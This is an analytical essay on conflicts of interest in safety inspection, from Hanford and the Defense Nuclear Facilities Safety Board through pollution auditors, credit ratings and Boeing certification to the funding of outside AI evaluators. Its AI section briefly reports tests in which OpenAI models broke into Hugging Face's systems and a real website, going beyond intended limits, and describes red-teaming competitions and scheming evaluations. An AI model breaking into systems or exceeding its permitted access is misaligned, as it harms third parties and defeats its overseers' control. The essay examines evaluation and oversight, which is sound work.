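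Tamosaitis wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents. In *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011), the board concluded that managers at both the department and its contractors discouraged people from reporting safety problems and delayed solving them. Several witnesses testified that raising a problem that might add cost or delay would damage a person's career. After refusing to accept technically unsound positions, one senior safety expert feared being removed next, and a senior department official confirmed under oath that this fear was justified.

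Two technical examples make the finding more convincing than general complaints about the atmosphere would.

The department's safety analyses assumed that radioactive particles released in an accident would settle out of the air at one centimetre a second. In July 2009, a Bechtel study found that the right figure for Hanford was between 0.1 and 0.3. Particles that settle more slowly stay in the air longer, so more could reach people outside the site, and the plant might need more safety equipment. The former head of the department's tank-waste office and its chief of nuclear safety testified that nobody had shared the study with them. The department kept using the less cautious figure until a consultant repeated the work in late 2010 and reached the same answer.

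The other example concerned plutonium. The project had ruled out an accidental nuclear chain reaction by assuming that plutonium particles in the waste were no larger than ten microns. A report that reached the project in August 2010 found that this was not a safe assumption, but nobody acted on it until February 2011. Staff then reviewed the report and concluded that they might no longer be able to dismiss a chain reaction as practically impossible. A different contractor, which operated the underground tanks, then stopped work on the affected tanks. This suggests that the information was serious enough to justify stopping work, and that the six-month delay mattered.

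The Board's finding has limits. It did not decide whether Tamosaitis's removal was illegal retaliation, and it found that people on the project already knew about the technical problems he had raised. Its investigation record is not public. The department's own safety office had also reviewed the project and reported that Bechtel's formal procedures were generally effective and that most staff did not share the concerns. But managers had escorted employees to their interviews for that review, which would make it harder to speak freely, and the review still found people who feared retaliation.

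### Why did the pressure survive?

Incentive fees may partly explain what happened at Bechtel's plant, though private ownership and a unit price cannot. The department had offered bidders a reward for cost savings, which gave Bechtel some financial reason to dislike expensive problems.

But the department's own managers, who earned no fee, behaved in a similar way. At a public hearing in October 2010, an expert witness declined to defend the department's figure for settling particles. Several people testified that senior officials rebuked the witness at a meeting afterwards. The witness also reported being pressed to change the testimony, but refused. Those officials were under pressure to finish the plant, as the Regulatory Unit's managers had been when they cancelled the inspection of BNFL.

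Bechtel could recover much of the cost of a delay from the government, but an engineer who caused the delay could permanently lose a career. The simplified example of a reimbursed contractor that loses nothing when it halts work leaves out this risk because it treats the company as a single person. The contract affects the company's incentives, but the company's managers decide whom to promote, listen to or send to the basement.

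The department responded with reforms, which it had carried out by 2015. According to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Closes Hanford Waste Treatment Plant Safety Recommendation* (2019), the department's Hanford office appointed a safety-culture adviser and set up a council run by employees. A new programme took complaints from employees of the department and of all its contractors on the site. Bechtel made particular managers responsible for safety culture. The Board closed its recommendation in July 2019, eight years after making it, though its staff still wanted more involvement from Bechtel's management and better surveys of employees.

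The Board could not have ordered any of these changes, but it had legal access to witnesses and documents, it could publish its findings, and the energy secretary had to respond. In this case, this was enough to get reforms on paper and some in practice. Some things still needed work, including the surveys that might have shown whether employees felt safer.

### Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats is the nuclear clean-up most often counted as a success. Even BNFL's former managers, writing about their own difficulties in Idaho, referred to the successful practices at Rocky Flats. Kaiser-Hill cleaned up and demolished the plant under a contract that reimbursed its costs and paid a fee, which grew if it finished early and spent less than the target. It finished in October 2005, more than a year ahead of schedule.

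Bechtel at Hanford and Kaiser-Hill worked under the same broad type of contract, with government ownership, reimbursed costs and incentive fees, but had very different experiences. One likely reason is that Kaiser-Hill had a clearer end point. It had to remove buildings and contamination, whereas Bechtel had to make an unfamiliar process work safely for decades. Kaiser-Hill could also close a building for good once it had dealt with the hazards inside, so finishing the job and reducing risk went together more often than at Hanford.

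The contract's reputation is based mainly on its cost and schedule, which are weak measures of safety. A fee for finishing early gives a contractor reason both to plan carefully and to rush, and the department still needed its own staff to tell which the contractor was doing.

### The public overseers in 2026

The department now has fewer people to do that. At Hanford, the number of federal employees fell from 305 to 209 in the financial year ending September 2025, according to Cary (2026), in *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff*, a newspaper report on a GAO study. GAO was particularly concerned about 29 engineers and scientists it considered critical to the mission. Training a replacement to direct some projects can take up to ten years. The department has shifted some tasks to the site's contractors, and officials told GAO that vacancies had not yet stopped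 any work. The lack of stoppages is only partly reassuring, because an office with too few inspectors is more likely to miss problems that should stop work.

During the federal shutdown in late 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the nuclear weapons sites, briefly sent most of its federal staff home. Its contractors continued nuclear operations, as the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) pointed out in a letter to the energy secretary. The Board continued its own oversight during this period.

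But the Board has been shrinking too, and by November 2025 only one of its five seats was occupied, after its acting chair, Thomas Summers, left (ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB plans to remain active safety monitor, it stresses in DOE letter* (2025)). The remaining member, Patricia Lee, has kept the agency working by using powers the Board had already delegated to its chair and staff. Some department officials argued that they did not have to answer certain requests because the Board no longer had a quorum. Lee replied that the department's legal duty to cooperate did not depend on one.

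The dispute grew in March 2026, when two senior department officials sent a memorandum with new instructions to its site managers. If managers thought a request from the Board might fall outside its authority, they were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters. They were also not to give the Board drafts of safety standards. The officials argued that the Board is only an advisory body, that its authority covers defence nuclear facilities and the standards in force, and that the department must protect its internal deliberations.

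In a letter of 29 April, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) answered that the law entitles it to "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. The energy secretary may refuse access to a person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the information for their duties, but may not overrule the Board about what its work requires. Congress strengthened these provisions after the department took a similar position in 2018. The memorandum also cited a rule that excludes the safety of atomic weapons from the Board's functions, but left out the next sentence of the law, which gives the Board access to any weapons information it needs for its other work.

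The Board has the better case on the wording of the law. The department is right that some buildings at its sites fall outside the Board's authority. But when the department removes passages about those buildings from safety reports, the Board has to trust that the department removed nothing relevant.

The restrictions have already affected the Board's work. The Board's staff wanted to review the electrical testers used on nuclear weapons at Pantex, the Texas plant where the weapons are assembled and dismantled. A faulty tester could send stray current into a nuclear explosive. NNSA took part in two meetings, then suspended its cooperation while it considered whether the Board had the authority to ask. The Board also requested a list of safety regulations that the department might allow to expire. It had not received the list by May 2026, when the department issued a rule adding expiry provisions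 to several of its regulations. The department now wants to exclude the Board from the stage before a rule changes, when the Board's advice is most useful.

In July the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) told Congress that these were the most significant access problems in its history. The department had explicitly refused eight requests in six months, including one for the technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at two Pantex facilities. NNSA described those reviews as meant only for internal use. The energy secretary had not replied to the April letter. In late November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the dispute was continuing.

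The department controls access to documents, meetings and sites, and it has been able to block a safety review without disputing any of the Board's technical findings. However, it does not choose the Board's members or pay them from its own budget, and it cannot stop the Board from publishing its complaints.

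## Do inspectors paid by those they inspect report leniently?

A factory that chooses and pays its own pollution auditor can replace one it dislikes, whereas the Department of Energy cannot replace the Safety Board. Financial auditors, most credit rating agencies and some vendors that test AI models are also chosen and paid by the organizations they assess. Economists have estimated how much this arrangement distorts reports in several of these markets.

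### Why a false pass can be profitable

Suppose an auditor finds a factory's emissions above the legal limit. The factory's managers would like a report that puts emissions just below it. They don't have to ask for one, because the auditor knows that they will choose an auditor again next year and that other firms want the work.

Let *R* be the profit that the auditor expects from this client in future, and *s* the amount by which an honest report raises the chance of losing the client. Honesty then costs the auditor *sR* on average. A false pass costs *dK*, where *d* is the chance that someone discovers it and *K* is what the auditor would lose as a result. Most people also dislike lying, so let *h* be the amount the auditor would give up to avoid it. A false pass benefits the auditor when

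*sR* > *dK* + *h*

In a hypothetical example, a client is worth $10,000 in future profit to its auditor, and an honest report raises the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. Honest reporting therefore costs the auditor $4,000 on average. A false report has a 1% chance of being discovered, which would cost the auditor $100,000, so lying costs $1,000 on average. The auditor is better off lying unless it would give up more than $3,000 to report honestly.

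Competition can make this worse by raising *s*, because a factory can leave an auditor whose report it dislikes only if there is another nearby. Competition also doesn't improve quality here as it usually does, because the factory buys the audit and gains from bad work, while its neighbours suffer from it. A lenient auditor can also charge less, since inventing a reading is cheaper than sending a sample to a laboratory.

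### When reputation, liability and professional standards help

A good reputation increases *K*, because an inspector known for accuracy has more to lose from exposure. This restrains a credit rating agency to some extent. If bonds it rates highly keep defaulting, investors will stop trusting its ratings, and companies will have little reason to pay for them.

But an inspector also has a reputation among its clients, who may prefer a lenient inspector. Reputation encourages accuracy only when the people who rely on the reports can discover errors reasonably soon and can take business away from the inspector. This incentive is weaker when one client provides much of the inspector's income, or when the inspector expects to leave the market before anyone discovers its mistakes.

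Liability also increases *K*, but only if someone can trace a loss to a particular report and prove the inspector was at fault. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) reports that the two major rating agencies, Standard and Poor's (S&P) and Moody's, settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities that contributed to the financial crisis. The losses were enormous, and the government could afford a long legal fight. Someone with asthma would struggle to show which factory's smoke had harmed them, let alone which auditor had approved it.

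Professional standards can increase *h* by making inspectors ashamed to sign a false report. They can also increase *d* if they require a fixed method and a written record, so that someone else can repeat the measurement. They help less when the inspector has to make a judgement, because a lenient judgement is hard to distinguish from an honest one.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

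The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its High Court has required highly polluting plants to hire a private firm to audit them every year. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test a different arrangement.

The existing system had strict rules on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could delist a firm for an inaccurate report. Yet plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300. Plants in the study paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors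 were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a reformed system and left the rest under the usual one.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
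| Fee | About 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees, fixed in advance |
| Re-checks | None that the auditors expected | Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of readings, without warning |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured a sample of plants audited under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 93% of those plants met the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

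The reforms reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Firms that worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, were also more likely to report violations at plants in the reformed system, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the comparison group. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

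The share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly, because most of the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. Many of these were so far above the limits that they could cut their pollution a great deal and still break the law. The dirtiest plants also had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, and about one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity supply at least once in the year before the study. If the regulator had ignored the audits, more truthful reports would have given the plants little reason to change.

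### Which of the Gujarat reforms worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of the individual reforms, because every plant in the reformed group received all of them. Separating them would have required several groups with different combinations of reforms, and there were too few plants to get useful estimates that way.

They also expected some of the reforms to fail if introduced alone. Random assignment reduces *s* nearly to zero, since the plant can no longer dismiss its auditor, but the auditor can still take a bribe or skip the visit. Re-checks raise *d*, but an auditor who still depends on the plant for next year's work may risk filing a false report. A higher fee pays for proper measurements, but without re-checks an auditor could keep the money and invent the readings.

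When auditors in the reformed group became eligible for accuracy bonuses in the second year, the pollution they reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But they all became eligible at the same time, so anything else that changed for them that season could have produced the same jump.

The higher fee is unlikely to explain the improvement by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an auditor who had previously taken no measurements would spend about 26,000 rupees more to do the job properly, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. Many auditors therefore earned no more from honest work than they had from inventing readings.

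The Gujarat auditors became much more accurate when their incentives changed, so most of their errors were probably not due to unconscious bias. Some psychologists have argued that auditors who are closely involved with a client cannot remain impartial however hard they try. Appeals to professional standards would do little to correct such bias, because the auditors would not realise that they were being lenient. Unconscious bias may matter more in work that depends on judgement, such as deciding whether a company's accounts are fair.

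Another limitation is that the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so they did not test whether plants would accept a compulsory charge for auditors they had not chosen.

### Do more competitors make vehicle inspectors more lenient?

Most American states that require emissions tests license private garages to carry them out. Garages earn little from the tests and far more from repairs. New York State fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a 2006 Jeep that costs over $2,200 a year to service and repair, about half of which is typically gross profit. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

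A study of 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 New York facilities from 2007 to 2010 compared garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. About 7% of cars failed, so roughly one more car passed out of every 100 that should have failed. The estimate was slightly higher after adjusting for neighbourhood and the car's mileage, age and model.

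This was not an experiment, so garages with many neighbours could differ in other ways, such as by learning repair techniques from each other. But the pattern was absent where garages had little to gain from leniency, both at facilities that tested only their owner's fleet, such as a city's police cars, and among luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

The effect of competition also depended on how easy it was to cheat. The test reads a car's onboard computer, and a mechanic can hide a fault by erasing the computer's memory shortly beforehand. The computer then needs time to recheck the car's systems. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two of these checks incomplete, but newer cars were allowed only one. Each additional rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on that of the newer cars.

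New garages responded to nearby competition about four times as strongly as established ones. They could not attract customers by charging less, and they had less reason to worry about their reputation because 40% of them closed within a year.

Competition explains only a small part of the cheating, though. Bennett and colleagues cite studies from California, Mexico and New York estimating that garages fraudulently pass between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail. Some of those studies covered older exhaust-gas tests, which are easier to fake. Even so, the figures suggest that a garage without close rivals has good reason to please its customers.

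In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits to catch cheats, then revoked the licences of 66 facilities and suspended those of 109 more. The combined total is equivalent to about 1.5% of the number of facilities in the study. An owner could reasonably think the risk of punishment was small, especially if the garage cheated on only a few cars.

### Does it matter who pays for credit ratings?

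A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. A better rating usually lets a company borrow at a lower interest rate. Agencies originally charged the investors who used their ratings, but in the early 1970s the large ones began to charge the companies whose bonds they rated.

Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings four years before S&P did. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave the bonds higher ratings than S&P did. After S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to raising one bond in five by a full category, and it saved the average issuer about $51,000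 a year in interest.

Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality. This supports the idea that S&P was responding to its new customers, since it had more to gain from pleasing large clients, and weak borrowers had more need of a lenient rating.

Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, offers another explanation for the same change. A company may share more private information with an agency it has hired, and the agency could then discover that some bonds were safer than they had looked. Consistent with this, Bonsall found that agencies paid by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults after the switch, and argued that the higher ratings were more informative.

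Rating agencies may have both learned more from their clients and given the important ones the benefit of the doubt. If so, banning issuers from paying for ratings would reduce bias but also some of the accuracy.

Later evidence is mixed. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) found that Moody's was slower to identify default risk than Rapid Ratings, an agency paid by subscribers, and ranked borrowers less accurately. *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou) found that after Moody's sold shares to the public in 2000, its ratings became more favourable to issuers than S&P's, particularly for clients with whom it had a greater conflict of interest. There was little sign that these higher ratings were more informative. Issuers paid both agencies throughout, so leniency seems to depend on the pressure to earn more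 from clients as well as on who the clients are.

Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that neither investor-paid nor issuer-paid ratings were consistently better. They compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, whereas Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. The comparison is good evidence that an agency paid by issuers can do careful work, but weaker evidence that payment has no effect, because the agencies also differ in their methods and resources. S&P might have been stricter still if investors had paid it.

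Investors also have their own interests, since some hold a company's bonds and gain if the price rises, while others have bet that it will fall. According to *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), the US Securities and Exchange Commission pointed out that staff at the rating agency Egan-Jones knew what some clients held. On at least three occasions, Egan-Jones's founder and main analyst learned which way a client had bet. Charging investors therefore creates a different conflict of interest, although investors with opposite bets may want ratings to err in opposite directions.

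It is also hard to make investors pay for ratings. In *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, Bongaerts (2019) builds a model in which investor-paid agencies are more accurate but do not take over the market, partly because some investors can benefit from the ratings without buying them.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new American aircraft before airlines can use it. It doesn't have enough staff to check everything, so the law lets it delegate some of the work to qualified employees of the manufacturer. The manufacturer pays these employees, known as authorized representatives, but they are supposed to act for the FAA. The arrangement is more than 50 years old, and aviation regulators in other countries use similar ones, because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone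 else.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Investigators found that the aircraft's new flight-control software, MCAS, contributed to both accidents. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft.

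In a Boeing survey that month, 39% of the company's authorized representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure". An FAA investigation that led to a settlement in 2015 had already found that some employees who were meant to represent the agency were representing Boeing's interests instead. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reported that Boeing later agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of pressure or interference. A fine of that size is unlikely to change the behaviour of a company with billions of dollars at stake in a new aircraft.

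An authorized representative has more to lose than an outside auditor with several clients, because the representative's only client is also their employer. *R* in the earlier formula could be the rest of a career. Some representatives still raised safety issues inside Boeing, but they did not pass them on to the FAA. The committee found that in several cases no rule required them to.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, which strongly criticises both Boeing and the FAA. But the Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion about the delegation system. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* found that Boeing's structure did "not ensure ODA personnel [the staff acting for the FAA] are adequately independent". The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first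 crash, even though both organisations had followed the established certification process.

This evidence shows that many representatives felt pressure and that important information did not reach the regulator, but not how often the pressure changed a technical decision or whether full-time FAA inspectors would have caught the fault. The committee also described cases in which senior FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including one about the 737 MAX's rudder cables. Like the officials who cancelled the inspection at Hanford, these managers accommodated a company they were meant to regulate even though it did not pay them.

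Boeing's concern for its reputation did not prevent the accidents either, although the company had a lot to lose. The 737 MAX was its best-selling aircraft, and regulators grounded it after the second crash. But the grounding came about two years after certification, while managers had to worry about cost and delivery dates every day. Concern for reputation protects the public only if managers take a distant and unlikely disaster seriously.

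### When is leniency a serious problem?

The largest distortions were in Gujarat and in the vehicle tests that were easy to fake. In both cases, the client wanted a pass more than an accurate result and could choose another inspector next time. The inspector could easily invent or manipulate a result and was unlikely to be caught. The victims were members of the public, who breathed slightly dirtier air and could not tell which inspector was responsible.

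The effects were smaller or absent where some of these conditions were missing. Fleet garages had no customers to lose, and the newer cars were harder to tamper with. Bond investors could compare two agencies' ratings and eventually see which companies defaulted, and they had reason to check because their own money was at risk.

These comparisons suggest that who pays the inspector is only part of the problem, and that an inspector paid by the client can still be accurate if other people can check the work and act on what they find. They do not show which condition matters most.

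Some kinds of inspection are much easier to check than others. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney within about ten days and measure the same pollutant. But a judgement that an accident is very unlikely can go untested for decades, because even a badly designed plant or aircraft may run for years without an accident.

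## Who tests AI systems for their developers, and who pays?

AI developers do most of the testing that they report. When a company releases an important model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes what the model can do, what risks it poses and how the company tested it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, linked every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 from outsiders.

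The same few outside organisations appeared in several developers' system cards, and some had received funding from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The organisations' funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than it would have been if funders and recipients had been matched at random.

The study could count only what developers, evaluators and funders disclose. A developer may leave an outside test out of its system card, and an evaluator may not mention a payment, so the true number of financial ties could be higher. The 68% is also a poor measure of how much each test mattered, because a quick benchmark counts as much as an investigation that takes weeks.

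### Testers on the developer's staff

Internal testers can test a model while it is still in training, and they know how the company built it, advantages that outsiders rarely match. But the developer pays their salaries and decides on their promotions. Their position is similar to that of the Boeing employees who acted for the aviation regulator, except that those employees had a formal duty to someone outside the company.

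A testing team's place in the company affects whom it has to please. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put its red team in the policy division, while its other safety and security teams belong to the technical side. Unlike similar groups at other developers, the red team also has the explicit task of publicising what it finds. Its position gives it some distance from the people who build the models, and its public role gives it a reason to report alarming results. Fortune added that the work improves Anthropic's reputation for safety, so the team might be biased towards dramatic findings rather than towards leniency.

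### Five outside testers

The market for outside testing is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular as examples of private evaluators. It also names two public bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). All six mostly measure what particular models can do, and focus less on how a company manages its security. Developers take part voluntarily.

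Private testers do different kinds of work and finance themselves in very different ways. METR, a non-profit, studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, or secretly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Irregular specialises in cybersecurity. Gray Swan runs competitions to break AI systems and sells software to test and protect them. Epoch AI, another non-profit, researches trends in AI and writes benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

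Most of the details in the table come from the organisations themselves: METR, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* and Epoch AI's *Funders*. Holmes's *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* reported who had hired Irregular.

| Organisation | Money from developers | Other support and interests |
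|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Donations; a large amount of free model use from developers |
| Apollo Research | Fees at market rates | Private investors and some philanthropy; develops a monitoring product |
| Irregular | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired it | $80 million from investors; also helps developers design defences |
| Gray Swan | Sells testing and protection to developers, which also sponsor prizes | Sells the same services to other businesses |
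| Epoch AI | Contracts priced at least as high as industry consultants' | Mostly donations; owns some AI and semiconductor shares |

METR goes furthest to avoid developers' money, and now refuses donations even from employees of the leading AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier described a looser rule that excluded only senior decision-makers and kept employ 

donations below half of METR's funding. METR also has a small contract with the European AI Office. Its independence is useful to developers too. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) then announced that METR and the non-profit Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour.

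METR depends on developers for free use of their models, both in evaluations and in its own research and engineering, and the developers could stop providing it at any time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that because companies grant testers access to unreleased models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

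METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR acknowledged in it that the need for good relationships with these companies had influenced the design of the exercise and some of METR's judgements. For instance, its staff had challenged a company's redactions only when they had strong reasons to, and had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. Its candour makes the report more credible, but also confirms that an evaluator can feel pressure from a company that does not pay it.

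Apollo Research takes the opposite approach and asks developers to pay the market price for its work, as clients do in established industries. It refuses any payment that depends on the outcome. It also refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates, and employees with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

Apollo Research (2026) announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It had raised money from investors to build products in a part of the company separate from its research. To protect its mission, it reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. That director can object, but the other two could outvote them. Apollo will reserve a second such seat if the board grows to six.

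Epoch AI depends mainly on one donor, the foundation Coefficient Giving. Epoch gives amounts for about $50 million of donations since 2022, and more than 95% of that came from the foundation. A change of priorities there could seriously damage Epoch's budget, whereas a developer that disliked its results could do little harm to it. Epoch also lists its larger contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, but not their values.

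### Government institutes and a shared vendor

Government institutes do not need developers' money, but they need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. OpenAI describes its work with CAISI and UK AISI as voluntary. UK AISI is also a customer and donor in the same small market. It helps fund METR and has sponsored one of Gray Swan's competitions.

Publicly funded testers can make mistakes too. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) described separate cybersecurity tests by UK AISI and Irregular in which its models had gone beyond the intended limits. UK AISI had deliberately connected its test to the internet but had not told the models what they could do there. Irregular had connected its test by mistake, and one of the models broke into a real website whose address happened to match that of a fictional target. Irregular told OpenAI about the incident and paused the tests, and OpenAI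 said it would continue to work with the firm.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents that summer, and eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) linked those to Irregular as well. When several developers use the same vendor, one error in its systems can affect them all. There are few alternatives, so clients would struggle to replace a vendor. This may give the vendor some protection when clients dislike an honest report, but it could also protect a vendor whose work is poor.

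### Fees, retainers and free access

OpenAI's rule that pay never depends on the result removes the most direct pressure on testers, but a developer can still decline to hire a tester again. That risk is the *sR* of the previous section, where *R* is the tester's future profit from the developer. METR earns no profit from developers, so for METR *R* would be the value of future access and free model use.

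A retainer, which is a fixed payment for a period such as a year, delays the risk of losing work over an unwelcome report. Suppose a vendor makes a profit of $50,000 on each of four tests a year. If the developer pays for each test separately, an unwelcome report on the first could cost the vendor the other three, or $150,000. Under a one-year retainer, the vendor would keep that $150,000 and risk only the renewal. By the last test, it would face the same risk as a vendor paid per test. A retainer also pays the same for careless work as for thorough work, at least until the client notices.

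A vendor paid a fixed fee has a reason to economise, because it keeps whatever it does not spend. Good tests can be expensive. Chris Canal, the head of the vendor EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy information about undisclosed software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. One leading developer dismissed his concern. A vendor could build a cheaper benchmark that still produced a score, and few readers of a system card would be able to tell. The pollution auditors in Gujarat faced the same temptation when their fees were too low to pay for proper measurements.

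Developers sometimes pay outsiders to review a test rather than run one. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained a version to see how dangerous someone else could make it. Few outside organisations could have repeated this experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to examine its methods and results. It changed the final procedure in response to some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting others. A review costs much less than a new experiment, but the reviewers have to rely on the developer's data.

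### Prizes for finding faults

A prize reverses the usual incentive because the tester earns money by reporting a fault. In a competition that Gray Swan ran with UK AISI, participants tried to make AI agents from several developers misbehave. According to Gray Swan, the prizes totaled $171,800. UK AISI was the main sponsor, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers also contributed. Google DeepMind and Anthropic added their money after the competition had started (Gray Swan, *Google DeepMind and Anthropic Join as Agent Red-Teaming Challenge Sponsors*).

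UK AISI also reviewed every appeal over whether an attempt had succeeded, so a developer could not withhold a prize just because the finding was embarrassing. Thousands of people take part in such competitions, so no participant has much reason to worry about losing a particular client. Gray Swan still has reason to worry, because it sells other services to developers. Government institutes have continued to use the company's platform, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes another of these collaborations.

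Individual rewards can be small. Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers* describes Kameron Bettridge, a security engineer who earned $10,000 from more than 1,000 Gray Swan challenges in almost a year, or less than $10 a challenge. Bettridge started for fun, and a system that pays so little probably relies on many people like him.

Prizes also become less attractive as a model improves. Suppose a tester finds one fault every 20 hours and earns $1,000 for it, or $50 an hour. The developer then fixes the easy faults, and the next one takes 200 hours to find. At the same prize, the tester earns $5 an hour and will probably stop looking. The developer would have to offer $10,000 to keep the tester's earnings at $50 an hour. If reports stop coming in, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the model has become safer or the prize has become too small.

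Whoever defines a flaw also decides what researchers will look for. OpenAI's safety bug bounty, a standing offer to pay researchers for reporting flaws, excludes tricks that only make a model use rude language, which is a sensible way to avoid paying for trivial findings. OpenAI also decides case by case whether to reward harmful flaws outside its listed categories, so a researcher who finds an unexpected kind of problem has to trust the company to recognise it. In the Gray Swan competition, by contrast, UK AISI could settle disputes.

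Prizes work best for faults that someone can demonstrate, such as a model leaking private data. They are less suited to broad questions, such as whether a model could carry out weeks of research without help, and they pay nothing for careful work that finds no fault. A fee can pay for both kinds of work, but it also lets the client punish the tester more easily, by not renewing the contract.

### Paying for human review and monitoring

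Some developers pay people to read a model's outputs and label the harmful ones, but how they pay these reviewers is mostly unknown. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI zero for its disclosures about how it paid the people who produced its training data, where they worked and how they were protected. Those workers may not be the ones who review outputs for safety, so this is only indirect evidence.

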